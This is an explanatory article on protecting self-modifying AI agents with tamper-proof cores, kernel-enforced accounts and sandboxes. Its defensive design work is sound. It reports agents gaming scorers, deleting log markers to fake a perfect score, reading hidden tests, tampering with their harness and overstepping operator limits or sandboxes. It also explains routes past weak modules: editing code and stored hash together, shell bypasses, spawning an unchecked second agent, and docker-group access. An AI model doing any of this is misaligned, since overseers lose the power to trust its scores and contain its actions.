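# Security modules for self-modifying AI agents: tamper protection, access controls and machine-bound kill switches

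## What a security module for a self-modifying agent has to do

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell or a file editor, and takes many steps towards a goal. Some agents run on their user's own computer, where they can read files, start programs and rewrite parts of themselves. A security module is the software or hardware that protects such an agent's code and instructions from modification, restricts the files and processes the agent can reach, and stops the agent when the machine it runs on changes. Most of the ideas come from operating systems, whose designers faced a related problem when people began to share computers and any user could write a program that attacked the others.

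### The parts of a local agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies agents like OpenClaw, an open-source agent first released in November 2025 that runs in an environment its user controls. These agents have two main parts, a model and a harness. The model is the neural network that produces text. The harness is the program around the model, made up of prompts, tools, memory and the loop that runs them. Much of what the harness needs is stored on disk as self-state, which is the memory, instructions and configuration that shape the agent's later behaviour.

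A run begins with an event, such as a message from the user or a timer. The harness assembles the session history, relevant memories and descriptions of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches its step limit. The model itself never touches the disk, because every effect on the computer comes from the harness or from a program that the harness has started.

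The model can run on the same computer as the harness or on a provider's server that the harness contacts over the network. If the model is remote, neither the agent nor a local security module can reach its weights (the numbers set by training), but the harness and the self-state are still on the computer. The module cannot switch off a remote model, but it can stop the harness and the programs the harness has started, and then the model's text has no further effect on that machine. If the model is local, the module also has to protect the file that holds the weights.

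An agent's behaviour can change without any change to its model's weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in reliability come from the software around the model. A coding agent with a record of the project's conventions and written procedures for recurring tasks works differently from the same model with a bare prompt. An agent that can edit those files can alter its own behaviour, and this is what self-modification usually means in practice. OpenClaw-style agents do it by installing skills, which are packages of written instructions that sometimes include code, or by editing their own program. The Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also rewrites its own code while the underlying model stays frozen. Self-modification includes trivial edits, such as recording a user's preferred date format, and serious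 ones, such as deleting the check on the agent's own file access.

### Three sources of harm

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why such an agent might do something dangerous: too much initiative, an honest misunderstanding, prompt injection, or a model with a goal of its own. The first two require the same thing of a security module, so they can be grouped as ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's incident log lists several such mistakes, including an agent misreading an instruction and deleting remote branches of a code repository, and an agent attempting migrations against a production database.

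Nothing in such cases is deliberately working against the module, so a check on the usual routes should catch many of them. The main danger to the check is an accident. This is a fairly real risk with a self-modifying agent, which might remove a path check that looks redundant while tidying its own code.

Prompt injection lets an outsider choose the agent's next action. The agent reads a file, page or message and mistakes text in it for instructions. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has no direct access to the machine but knows the agent's source code and default configuration, including where it keeps its logs. Under that assumption, the module has to withstand attacks designed by someone who has read its code. Rules in the agent's instructions are a weak defence, because only the model interprets them and later text can override them. Injected text that reaches the agent's memory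 can also outlast the session.

How often injection succeeds depends heavily on the product. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, where an automated check reviews the agent's actions. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5.83% of attempts with a comparable review switched on and in 19.03% with full access. The test used attacks fixed in advance, so a success rate of zero is weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts.

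The third source is a model that pursues an aim its operator did not give it. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not currently see this in practice. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long-running work that had continued past limits set by its operators, and the company then paused access to it. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI's model was apparently still working on tasks that people had assigned. The distinction matters less for the design of a module, because in both cases the pressure comes from a model that is already on the machine, can read the module's code and can keep trying for hours.

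A module that copes with mistakes may therefore fail completely against the other two. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force, traced the weakness of the computers of the day to designers who had assumed a benign environment and built controls to contain errors. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), found that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidents and almost none against deliberate attacks. Anderson therefore rejected the inference that an operating system must be secure because it already has to protect its users from one another's faulty programs. Likewise, if a module stops every stray write during a month of normal use, that does not show it would stop a deliberate attack.

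Anthropic's figures suggest that a person who approves each action would be a poor substitute for the module. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session showed a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these figures to support a change to its own product, and the testers might have taken more care on their own projects. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, auto mode let through 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. Human review and auto mode both reduce harm, but neither sets a limit that holds regardless of what the model produces.

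### What the operating system provides

An operating system can set such a limit. Its central part, the kernel, controls the hardware. Ordinary programs must send the kernel a request, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or use anything else beyond their own memory. The kernel decides whether to allow the request based on the principal, the identity under which the program runs, which is usually a user account. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the general scheme, in which subjects, such as users and processes, request operations on objects, such as files and network sockets.

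A local agent that a user launches from her own account runs as that user. The kernel applies the same permissions to the agent's requests as to those from her text editor, so by default the agent can change whatever she can change, including its own program.

Pirch and colleagues base their analysis on comparing an agent to an operating system. The model corresponds to an untrusted user, the tools to system calls, and the agent's runtime (the core of the harness) to the kernel. The comparison is useful partly because it shows what protection the runtime lacks. The processor helps a real kernel keep user programs out of its memory, but many current agents handle the model, tools, memory and file access in a single trust domain, with no separate layer underneath to enforce the rules.

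The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. If the kernel enforces a rule, the base includes the hardware and the kernel. If the harness enforces it, the base also includes the harness and every library the harness loads. A smaller base leaves fewer places for a fault, but shrinking the harness does not by itself shrink the base. Nanobot, one of the agents in the study, has a core loop of under 6,000 lines and leaves most functions to separate tools. Pirch and colleagues point out that moving code out of the core helps only if that code also loses privileges.

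### The reference monitor

Anderson's report introduced the standard by which engineers still judge such mechanisms. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what that program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in the cells. Whatever hardware and software carries out the checking has to meet three requirements:

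1. **It is always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
2. **It is protected from tampering.** If a program or a person can alter the mechanism, nobody can rely on its decisions.
3. **It is small enough to verify.** Someone must be able to analyse and test it completely, or there is no basis for claiming that the other two hold.

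Anderson applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of GCOS ran with that confinement suspended, even while acting for a user, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS itself is counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and a number of test attacks had already succeeded against it.

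The concept has limits that matter on a laptop. It assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, that the hardware works and that somebody physically guards the machine.

### A module built into the agent

Consider an agent on a Linux laptop, running under its user's account, with its files in three directories.

| Directory | Contents | What the agent should be able to do |
|---|---|---|
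| Protected core | The security module, its policy and the tests that judge the agent's edits | Read and run, never change |
| Adaptable state | Memory, working instructions and other parts open to revision | Read, and change within limits |
| Project | The user's code and documents | Read and change as the task requires |

The simplest security module for this agent is a library that the agent's own program imports when it starts. The library computes a hash of its source code, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes, and compares it with a value stored at installation. It checks every path the agent's file tools request against a list and refuses anything outside it. Finally, it reads a hardware identifier from the laptop and exits if it differs from the recorded one.

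This is useful against ordinary mistakes. It would detect a botched update to its own source, provided the file still ran, and block a write to a mistyped path.

One careful reader could get through the module's few hundred lines in an afternoon. But the module is a library that runs inside the agent's program, so its correct operation also depends on the harness, the language interpreter and all the other libraries in the same process. These are all part of the trusted computing base, which makes it much larger than the module itself.

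The requirement of constant invocation is harder to meet. The path check runs only when the agent's file tools call it. A shell command starts a separate program, which makes its own system calls without going through the imported library. If an agent can start other programs, the check has to be in the kernel, which handles every program's system calls.

The module fails to protect itself against tampering. The agent runs under the user's account, which can write to the module's source, the stored hash and the list of paths. The agent's code also shares a process with the module, so it can change the copy in memory. The hash doesn't prevent tampering, because the module checks its own code against a reference value that the agent can also change. Matching changes to the code and the hash would pass the check, and deleting the check would raise no alarm. The hardware test has the same flaw,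 which is one reason some designs use a TPM, a component that holds keys outside the agent's files. The path list can exclude the protected core, but only for requests that are checked against the list, and requests made through a shell command are not.

Some real agents show the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues installed OpenClaw and three similar agents in virtual machines, used the recommended settings where they could, and monitored from the kernel whether each attack succeeded within three attempts. OpenClaw, which does not confine itself by default, let an attacker overwrite its core files. The other three resisted that attack, and each ran the agent or its tools in a sandbox, an environment that limits which resources a program can reach. However, one of them, the security-focused IronClaw, let an attacker manipulate its configuration. The study tested only default setups and direct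 attacks, so it does not show whether the three would withstand a more patient attacker.

The built-in module is flawed because it runs with the same permissions as the agent it is supposed to restrain. Anderson thought local patches were unlikely to secure a finished system. The example supports that view on a small scale, because the agent could also change a fourth check added to the same library.

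## Deciding which parts of itself the agent may change

A designer has to decide what else belongs in the protected core before putting the security module out of the agent's reach. The core has to cover everything that governs the agent while still letting the agent make the improvements that self-modification was meant to allow.

A simple starting rule is that the agent may change how it works, but not anything that determines its grade or permissions. A grade is any judgement that decides whether an edit is kept, such as a test result. Permissions are the files, programs and network connections the agent can use.

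The Darwin Gödel Machine gives some idea of how much an agent can still improve under the rule. After 80 rounds of self-modification, Zhang and colleagues' best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. The useful changes included editing files more precisely and making several attempts at each task. In a comparison run where the original agent did all the editing, progress tapered off early, so freezing the agent's way of working limits its improvement.

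The code that stored the agents and chose which one to modify next stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues kept it fixed to save computation. They suspect that this held the system back, but they did not test a version in which the code could change.

### Sorting the components

Few files carry a label that shows what they decide, so the rule needs a procedure:

1. List everything that shapes a run. Besides the agent's program, prompts, tools and memory, the list should include libraries, start-up scripts, scheduled jobs, stored passwords and logs.
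2. Put whatever decides permissions into the core. This covers the module, its policy, the program that launches the agent and the agent's credentials.
3. Add whatever decides whether an edit survives, including the scoring code, the test data, the pass marks and the archive of earlier versions.
4. Trace what each core component reads. If it relies on a file that the agent can write, either move that file into the core or have the core produce the information itself.
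5. Treat the rest as adaptable, but leave doubtful items in the core at first. The designer can release a file later, whereas locking a file is little help if the agent has already changed it.

Some files need to be split. A single configuration file might hold both the user's preferred date format, which is adaptable, and the list of directories the agent may open, which belongs in the core. Prompts can also contain permissions. If a prompt tells the agent never to touch the payroll folder, the designer should move that limit into the module's policy.

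For the laptop agent described earlier, the result might look like this:

| Component | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security module, path list, launcher | Core | They decide what the agent can reach |
| Credentials for the model and other services | Core, hidden from the agent | A copy would work outside the module's control |
| Tests, pass marks, spending limit | Core | They decide which edits survive |
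| Test data held back from the agent | Core, hidden from the agent | The agent could fit its edits to the answers |
| Archive of earlier versions | Core | It offers a way back from a bad edit |
| Prompts, tools, written procedures | Adaptable, after testing | They are how the agent works |
| Facts about the user and the project | Adaptable | They need small, frequent updates |

### The Infinity Machine's kernel and genome

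*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) applies a version of this rule to a research agent that looks for answers a program can check, such as a smaller circuit. Ganesan is an independent researcher, and nobody else appears to have evaluated the system yet.

Ganesan calls the protected part the kernel (distinct from the operating system's kernel) and the editable part the genome. The kernel holds the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget controls, the archive and a gate that every edit must pass. The genome holds prompts, tools, skills and a playbook of lessons from earlier runs. It also holds the instructions of the meta agent, which proposes edits, so the system can revise how it improves itself but not the test of whether a revision helped.

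An edit passes through the gate in stages. The meta agent submits the edit and states the evidence for it and the problems it should fix. The kernel then compares files to check that the edit changes at most 12, all in the genome, and leaves every kernel file byte-for-byte identical. Next, the kernel runs the edited agent on three held-in tasks, which the improvement process has access to, and two held-out tasks, which it does not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score may not fall by more than 0.03 on either group. The cost may be at most 1.5 times that of the current version. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the edit for a person to review, since such a jump may mean the agent has found a flaw in the tests.

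The file comparison is the most dependable of these checks because it requires no judgement. The score checks are weaker. Ganesan ran each task with a single random seed, so chance could easily hide a small change or look like one. All five tasks are programming exercises, such as parsing a data file or packing bins, and none measures whether the agent still stays within its limits. The cost limit is relative to the version in use, so four accepted edits that each reached the limit would multiply the cost by about five. Comparing every candidate with a fixed early version as well would prevent this.

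So far the gate has graded only one change that the system derived from its own experience. The change added four pieces of advice to the playbook, including one to avoid searches that earlier notes had already tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the held-in tasks and stayed at the maximum of 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The kernel rejected the edit because the edited version cost 2.02 times as much as the current one. Ganesan considers the gain within noise and reports no evidence yet that the system improves itself. This case shows that the cost check works, but not whether the gate would catch a harmful edit.

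Grading that change took 57 minutes and cost $8.22. That may be acceptable for an occasional revision of a working procedure, but not for every fact the agent notes about a project, so in the table above, procedures go through testing and the agent records facts directly.

The kernel was probably too large, because it included the list of search strategies from which each run drew its instructions. These strategies affect how the agents work but not how they are graded, so under the rule they belong in the genome. Ganesan wrote new strategies by hand for three kinds of problem, and some of the system's better results came in the sessions that followed. The next version may let the meta agent propose strategies through the gate.

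### A protected scorer can still be wrong

Write protection prevents changes to a scorer but does not correct mistakes already in it. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one round of search, without needing to alter a protected file. Those scorers graded solutions to research problems, but a gate that evaluates edits to the agent relies on the same kind of program.

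One task was to build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers, measured by its number of adjustable parameters. An agent cut its count from five to one by rewriting four parameters as fixed constants, which the parameter counter did not include. In a search for a quantum error-correcting code, the partial-credit formula gave an invalid candidate a score of 0.81, higher than the 0.80 it gave the best confirmed code.

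The other two incidents came from a search for planets in telescope data. A planet that passes in front of its star causes a small dip in the star's light. Agents claimed credit for dips several times larger than the star's brightness, which were instrument errors. After Ganesan tightened the checks, an agent noted that two categories of finding had no cap on credit and submitted 279 entries in them.

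Ganesan credits hidden test data with much of the defence against such behaviour, but it did not prevent the first planet incident. When Ganesan rescored that list under stricter rules, the public score fell from 94.5 to 30.5 and the hidden score from 77.5 to 21.75. Both had been inflated, presumably by the same lenient rules. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat the solution they started from, but eight of those did so at least partly because of a scorer that Ganesan later corrected.

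In two of the four incidents, the agent had described the exploit in its notebook or final message before Ganesan found it in the scores. Reading those notes is an easy extra check, but it works only as long as agents write down their exploits.

In its autonomous mode, the Infinity Machine chooses a problem and writes the program that grades solutions to it, a job the rule would reserve for the core. Three checks replace a person's approval. The kernel runs the grader on examples with known answers. A second agent looks for invalid solutions that the grader would accept. After the search ends, a third agent, which never sees the grader, checks the result.

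In one autonomous run, an agent looked for a better sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order. The record for 31 inputs was 180 comparisons, and fewer is better. The agent entered the two ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364.

None of the checks caught the error. The examples tested whether the grader accepted valid networks and counted their comparisons correctly, but not whether better networks scored higher. The grader rejected all 23 invalid solutions that the second agent wrote. The error did no harm because no agent found a network with 179 comparisons, which the system would have failed to report. Ganesan now plans to test the ordering of scores as well.

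An agent can still contribute useful tests to a local security module. The safest arrangement is to let those tests block an edit but never override a failure in the core's own tests. The worst a faulty test from the agent can then do is block a good change.

### Information that reaches the core

The agent may also be able to influence a component it cannot edit. On a PC, ordinary programs run at a privilege level called ring 3 and cannot write to the memory of the operating system's kernel in ring 0, but the kernel acts on information they supply, such as the name of a file to open. Similarly, an agent that controls what a protected module reads can steer the module's decisions, which is a serious objection to any design that protects only the module's files.

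In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix a fault in which the model wrote out an imaginary tool call, complete with results, instead of using the tool. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran. A checking function then searched the model's own text for those markers, which would show that the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers hid this function from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

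One version of the agent removed the code that wrote the markers. It received a perfect score but still had the original fault. The checking function was intact, but it relied on markers written by code the agent could edit.

The system's other safeguards were of little use here because they do not make a score trustworthy. Each agent ran in an isolated sandbox with a strict time limit, and the researchers monitored changes and recorded every agent's ancestry. These measures limit damage to the host and help people reconstruct what happened.

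The core can address this by gathering its own evidence where it can. In this experiment, a program outside the agent could have run the tools and kept the log. The Infinity Machine's kernel, for example, records tool calls itself and scores each solution in a separate sandbox. When the core has to accept information from the agent, it can at least check it. The same kernel compares the meta agent's predictions about an edit with the measured results, and uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing. The agent will always have some influence over its grade, because the grade has to depend on something the agent has produced.

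Information can also leak from the core to the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exploited the checks more often when they could see them. A related leak affected HyperAgents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit its own procedure for making edits. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that the hidden tests and reference solutions remained in the version history of the files the agent received. In some preliminary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved them. Roesner and Kohno removed the history from the agent's copy. A designer should check old versions, backups and logs for leftover test data before assuming that it is hidden.

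### Tampering in recorded runs

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) tries to measure how often agents make edits that undermine their own evaluation or controls. It counts an edit as harness tampering if the edit makes the agent look better without making it more capable, or if it breaks a condition that the harness should satisfy. The definition doesn't depend on the model's intent, so an innocent mistake can qualify.

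They classify each case in two ways. The first is the job that the affected code does in the improvement loop:

- execution, which runs a version of the agent
- evaluation, which turns its output into scores
- selection, which chooses the versions to keep
- recording, which stores results and decisions
- propagation, which passes records and memory to later rounds

The second is which of seven obligations the edit breaks. A measurement should support the conclusion drawn from it, a record should match what happened, and a calculation or decision should follow its proper procedure. The agent should stay within its access limits, and protected files should remain intact. Each result should be attributed to its true source, and no required item should be missing. For example, if an edit replaces a computed accuracy with 100% just before the program saves it, the job is recording, and the broken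 obligation is that a record should match what happened.

The designer can use the five jobs as a checklist for the third step of the sorting procedure by asking which files perform each one. Access limits and protected files account for only two of the seven obligations, so a module that enforces just those two would leave the other five uncovered.

Real edits have no verified labels, so Wang and colleagues built a test set with known answers. They took recorded changes from HyperAgents, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol insert pairs of edits, one tampered and one benign, at the same place and with the same apparent purpose. This produced 1,765 samples for judging a marked piece of code and 1,801 for finding the tampering in a whole change.

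Claude Opus 5 was right 90.4% of the time on marked code. Finding the tampering was harder. GPT-5.6 Sol located 86.7% of the tampered edits and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the benign ones. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna located 74.9% and wrongly flagged 6.3%, at about 3% of Sol's cost. A small model that the researchers trained for the job located 83.4% but wrongly flagged 81.2% of the benign edits, which makes it nearly useless on its own. Even the best auditors often misidentified the type of tampering.

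Wang and colleagues then used Luna to examine published runs of the three systems above and two others, ADAS and ScientistOne. In ADAS, a fixed agent designs new agents. ScientistOne is a research system that edits its workspace but not its harness.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Findings per iteration | Findings in the final best agent (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
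| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

These figures show how often Luna flagged something, which may differ a good deal from how often tampering occurred. The real runs have no verified labels, although the researchers inspected a sample by hand. Subtracting 6.3% from each rate would not correct for false alarms, because the 6.3% applies to each benign edit in the test set, while the rates in the table apply to whole iterations, which can contain many edits. If an iteration contained ten harmless edits and Luna flagged each with an independent probability of 6.3%, it would flag about 48% of clean iterations. Luna also missed a quarter of the tampered edits in the test, so it probably missed some in the real runs.

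The comparison between systems is hard to interpret for the same reason. Tampering rates do not consistently rise with how much of the loop the agent can edit. HyperAgents lets its agent edit more of the loop than the Darwin Gödel Machine does and has a higher rate, but ADAS has the highest rate of all, even though the agent that makes its edits is fixed.

The last column is more useful to a designer. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent, after 80 to 100 iterations. Even if many of these were false alarms, their persistence shows that later iterations do not reliably remove an early edit. The module should therefore check each edit before any later version builds on it. A model such as Luna could be one of the checks, able to block an edit but not to approve one.

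### An agent that writes another agent

An agent that can run arbitrary code could avoid its checks without editing itself, by writing and starting a second agent in the project directory with the same tools and none of the checks. The core's files would be unchanged, so a file comparison would raise no alarm. Editing and replacing are already hard to distinguish in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where every self-modification produces a new agent alongside the old one.

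This objection is decisive against a module that limits only one program, as the built-in module does with its path check. The gate controls which version the launcher starts next, but not which programs the agent runs before then. Operating systems can make every program the agent starts inherit its restrictions, so the second agent could reach no more files than the first.

The second agent would also need a model. If the core holds the credentials and contacts the model on the agent's behalf, any other program must also go through the core, which can count and limit the calls. The Infinity Machine keeps credentials out of its agents' sandboxes. This is harder with a local model, because any program that can read the weights can try to run them. The core would have to run the model itself and prevent the agent from reading the weights file.

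Both objections support an immutable control layer, in effect a reference monitor for everything the agent does to the outside world. Zhang and colleagues briefly suggest something similar, an unmodifiable part that could evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. The main advantage of such a layer is that its limits do not depend on the quality of any test. If a bad edit passes the gate, the agent may work badly or misuse the access it has, but it gains no new access. To preserve this advantage, the designer should keep permissions independent of grades, so that a high score never gives the agent more access.

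The agent should not be able to change the layer, but the owner should, because it will need repairs. Ganesan rewrote the planet-search checks four times and corrected several other faults in the kernel, including one that had kept the first 16 problem runs out of the system's memory. If nobody had been able to change the kernel, these mistakes would have been permanent. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, which is another reason to keep the layer small.

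A designer might also require two independent reviewers to agree before a risky change takes effect, but this helps only if the reviewers are likely to make different mistakes. In the case of the reversed score, the agent that audited the grader assumed the score ran in the intended order and missed the reversal. Roesner and Kohno watched a committee of three model reviewers, each with a different prompt, endorse harmful edits because the edits raised the score.

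### Evaluation data from outside

Many designers will use tests that others have published. If the evaluation data is corrupted, bad edits can pass a gate that is working as designed. Roesner and Kohno studied this problem in three self-modifying coding systems and suggested several defences.

They first recommend combining any outside benchmark with an internal one that rewards the properties the agent must keep, such as writing secure code. For a local agent, the internal tests belong in the core. They also recommend explicit security guidance for the component that proposes edits, which all three systems lacked. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to corrupt than the other two, apparently because its instructions asked for general improvements and discouraged fixes for particular tasks, though this protection seems to have been accidental.

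A reviewer that can veto insecure changes helps, but its veto has to be independent of the benchmark. Roesner and Kohno added such a reviewer, itself a model, to one system's review committee. In the first round, it approved an edit that weakened security, on the grounds that the tests required it. In the second, it would approve only a safer version. They therefore propose a veto that the system enforces mechanically, whatever the effect on the benchmark score. They also advise auditing both the benchmarks and the resulting agents with ordinary security analysis tools, and see a role for human supervision.

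Repairing a corrupted agent is difficult. Roesner and Kohno continued to evolve one corrupted agent from each system on clean tests, and the flaw remained in all three. A general security benchmark did no better. Tests they wrote with knowledge of the flaw reduced its effects but removed it completely in only one system. Restoring a version from before the suspect data arrived is likely to be more reliable. To do that, the owner needs an archive that the agent cannot alter and a record of the evaluation data used for each version.

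## Choosing where the security module runs

The module that guards the laptop agent's core is still a library inside the agent's program. A designer can move the module into a separate process, or run it and the agent under different accounts. The designer can also put the agent in a container or virtual machine and keep the module outside, or give the module its own hardware-isolated virtual machine. The more isolated the module is from the agent, the more protections the agent has to break before it can switch the module off. Greater isolation also takes more set-up work and memory, and slows the system somewhat. The hardware-isolated virtual machine needs a processor that wasn't for sale when the designers of that arrangement tested it.

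### Inside the agent's program

The agent can edit or bypass a built-in module without breaking anything, and the owner has to trust everything else in the same process. But the module adds almost no overhead, and installing it doesn't require administrator rights.

Commercial coding agents share part of this weakness. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and found that the agents check access in individual tools rather than around the whole process. A write that the file tool refused went through when made from the shell. Li and colleagues also looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full counterpart, and 65, mostly protections, had none. The experiments tested whether a boundary held, so they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

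A second model that reviews each action can help, but the reviewer Li and colleagues tested read text the agent controlled, so the agent had some influence over the verdict.

Developers who run tools directly on the host also tend to choose lighter checks. In *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026), a survey of agent frameworks, every project that isolated execution in a container had a policy engine (a component that checks actions against written rules), compared with 23% of the other projects. This may just be because careful developers do both.

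### A separate process under the same user

If the module runs as its own process, the processor and the kernel separate its memory from the agent's. A crash in the agent no longer stops the module, and an edit to the agent's program no longer removes it.

A module that runs as a separate process under the agent's account is vulnerable because the kernel grants permissions by account. With the permissions it already has, the agent can end the module's process or change the file it starts from. Every other program the user runs can do the same, so the user's browser and shell scripts are part of the trusted computing base. A launcher that refuses to start the agent without the module is a sensible precaution against crashes, but the agent can edit the launcher too.

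This arrangement adds only a background process and a short delay to each request, but it also adds little security. Linux has some ways to restrict a process without a second account. Landlock, for example, lets a process permanently give up access to files for itself and its children, and a launcher can apply it before the agent starts.

### A separate principal enforced by the kernel

A more general fix is to run the agent under an account that cannot write to the module. The kernel then blocks any attempt to change it, whether the request comes from a file tool, a shell command or a second agent that the first one wrote. The agent cannot end the module's process either, because an ordinary account can only signal its own processes.

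To disable the module now, the agent needs a flaw in the kernel or the help of a more privileged program. The owner has to trust the hardware, the kernel and everything that runs as root, the administrator account. This is far more than Anderson thought anyone could verify. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code, although a given laptop runs only some of them.

The arrangement hardly slows the agent, because the kernel already checks permissions on every file the agent opens. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, since an administrator has to create the accounts, and the user and the agent need a project directory that both can write to. The arrangement also cuts off the agent's access to the user's saved logins and private files, which is largely its purpose.

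### Access to the Docker daemon

A privileged program can undo all this even if it has no bugs. Docker runs containers, which are groups of processes that share the host's kernel but have a restricted view of its files, processes and network. A background program, the Docker daemon, creates the containers on request and runs as root by default.

Docker warns that only trusted users should control its daemon, because the daemon can share any host directory with a container, including the root directory, without limiting the container's access. A process in such a container can rewrite the module, its policy or anything else on the laptop. The kernel's rules permit this because the request comes from a program running as root. Docker therefore also warns that the docker group, whose members can use the daemon without an administrator password, grants root-level privileges.

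Many projects run their tests in containers, so an owner who gives a coding agent its own account may also add that account to the docker group. Doing so effectively makes the agent an administrator.

Docker's *Rootless mode* explains that the daemon and its containers can run without root privileges inside a user namespace, where a process may appear to be root while the host's kernel treats it as an ordinary user. The similar userns-remap setting is not a substitute here because it leaves the daemon running as root.

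In rootless mode, a container can access no more than the account that runs the daemon can. If the daemon runs under the user's account, an agent that controls it can still access all her files. The rootless daemon should therefore run under the agent's own account, where it adds nothing to the agent's permissions. The owner also has to disable any root daemon already on the machine, or at least deny the agent access to it.

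Docker's *Troubleshooting* lists the drawbacks of rootless mode. Networking is generally slower, and limits on memory and processor time work only on systems with certain newer components. Rootless mode also doesn't support AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts individual programs. Ubuntu 24.04 and later restrict user namespaces by default, so some installations need an extra security profile. For an agent that only runs tests, these drawbacks are minor compared with giving it root access to the laptop.

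### Outside a container or virtual machine

The designer can also put the whole agent in a container and leave the module on the host. To reach the module, the agent has to find a kernel flaw or a mistake in the container's configuration, such as an unnecessary shared directory. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. An agent that takes over that kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. The owner has to trust the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the module.

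A wrapper can partly protect an agent that was not designed for security. One of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, NemoClaw, is OpenClaw inside a container with restricted file access and a network filter. All 16 of their attacks succeeded against OpenClaw alone, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw. The wrapper prevented changes to core files and configuration and kept credentials away from the attacker. It did not prevent tampering with the agent's memory or logs, presumably because both were inside the container with the agent. A log that the owner wants to rely on should be kept outside the container.

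*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with few virtual devices, and runs a monitor on the host. Writes to the user's files and all network requests cross the boundary in the same form, whether they come from a tool or from a script the agent has just written. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request. Hempel and colleagues call this negligible next to the time the model takes. The delay would be noticeable in a large software build, where 10,000 file operations in a row would take 19 seconds longer.

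Their design confines even a fully hostile agent, but they assume that the agent cannot escape from the microVM. The design also doesn't settle which actions the monitor should permit. In one of their examples, a web page tells the agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits a change to the project. Many projects use such hooks legitimately, so a monitor that has to decide immediately must either block useful work or let a planted script through.

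Kairos can hold the write in a temporary copy while the agent continues, and decide once it has seen what the hook does. A language model makes the decisions that the written policy leaves open. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, this design reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without any defence. A version that used the same boundary but refused everything the policy could not approve was about as secure, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

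Docker already offers laptop owners this kind of separation through microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS and Windows (Docker, 2026). According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs*, each sandbox has its own kernel and a private Docker daemon, so the agent can run containers without touching the host's daemon. The main drawbacks are the memory needed for another operating system and some work to share the project. The agent can still damage any files the owner lets it write to.

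### Airlock's two confidential virtual machines

An agent that escapes from its virtual machine may reach the host that the module runs on. Several agents escaped from sandboxes in 2026. In response, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) presented a design that keeps the module out of reach even after an escape. The design relies on confidential virtual machines, in which the hardware protects memory and running state from the host's operating system and hypervisor. These are one form of trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can run even if the machine's other software is hostile.

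Airlock uses two confidential machines. One holds the agent with its tools and subagents. The other, the Airlock machine, holds the policies, the credentials and the program that enforces the rules. That program comes from OpenShell, Nvidia's software for confining agents. If both parts shared one machine, an agent that took over the machine's kernel would also control the security module.

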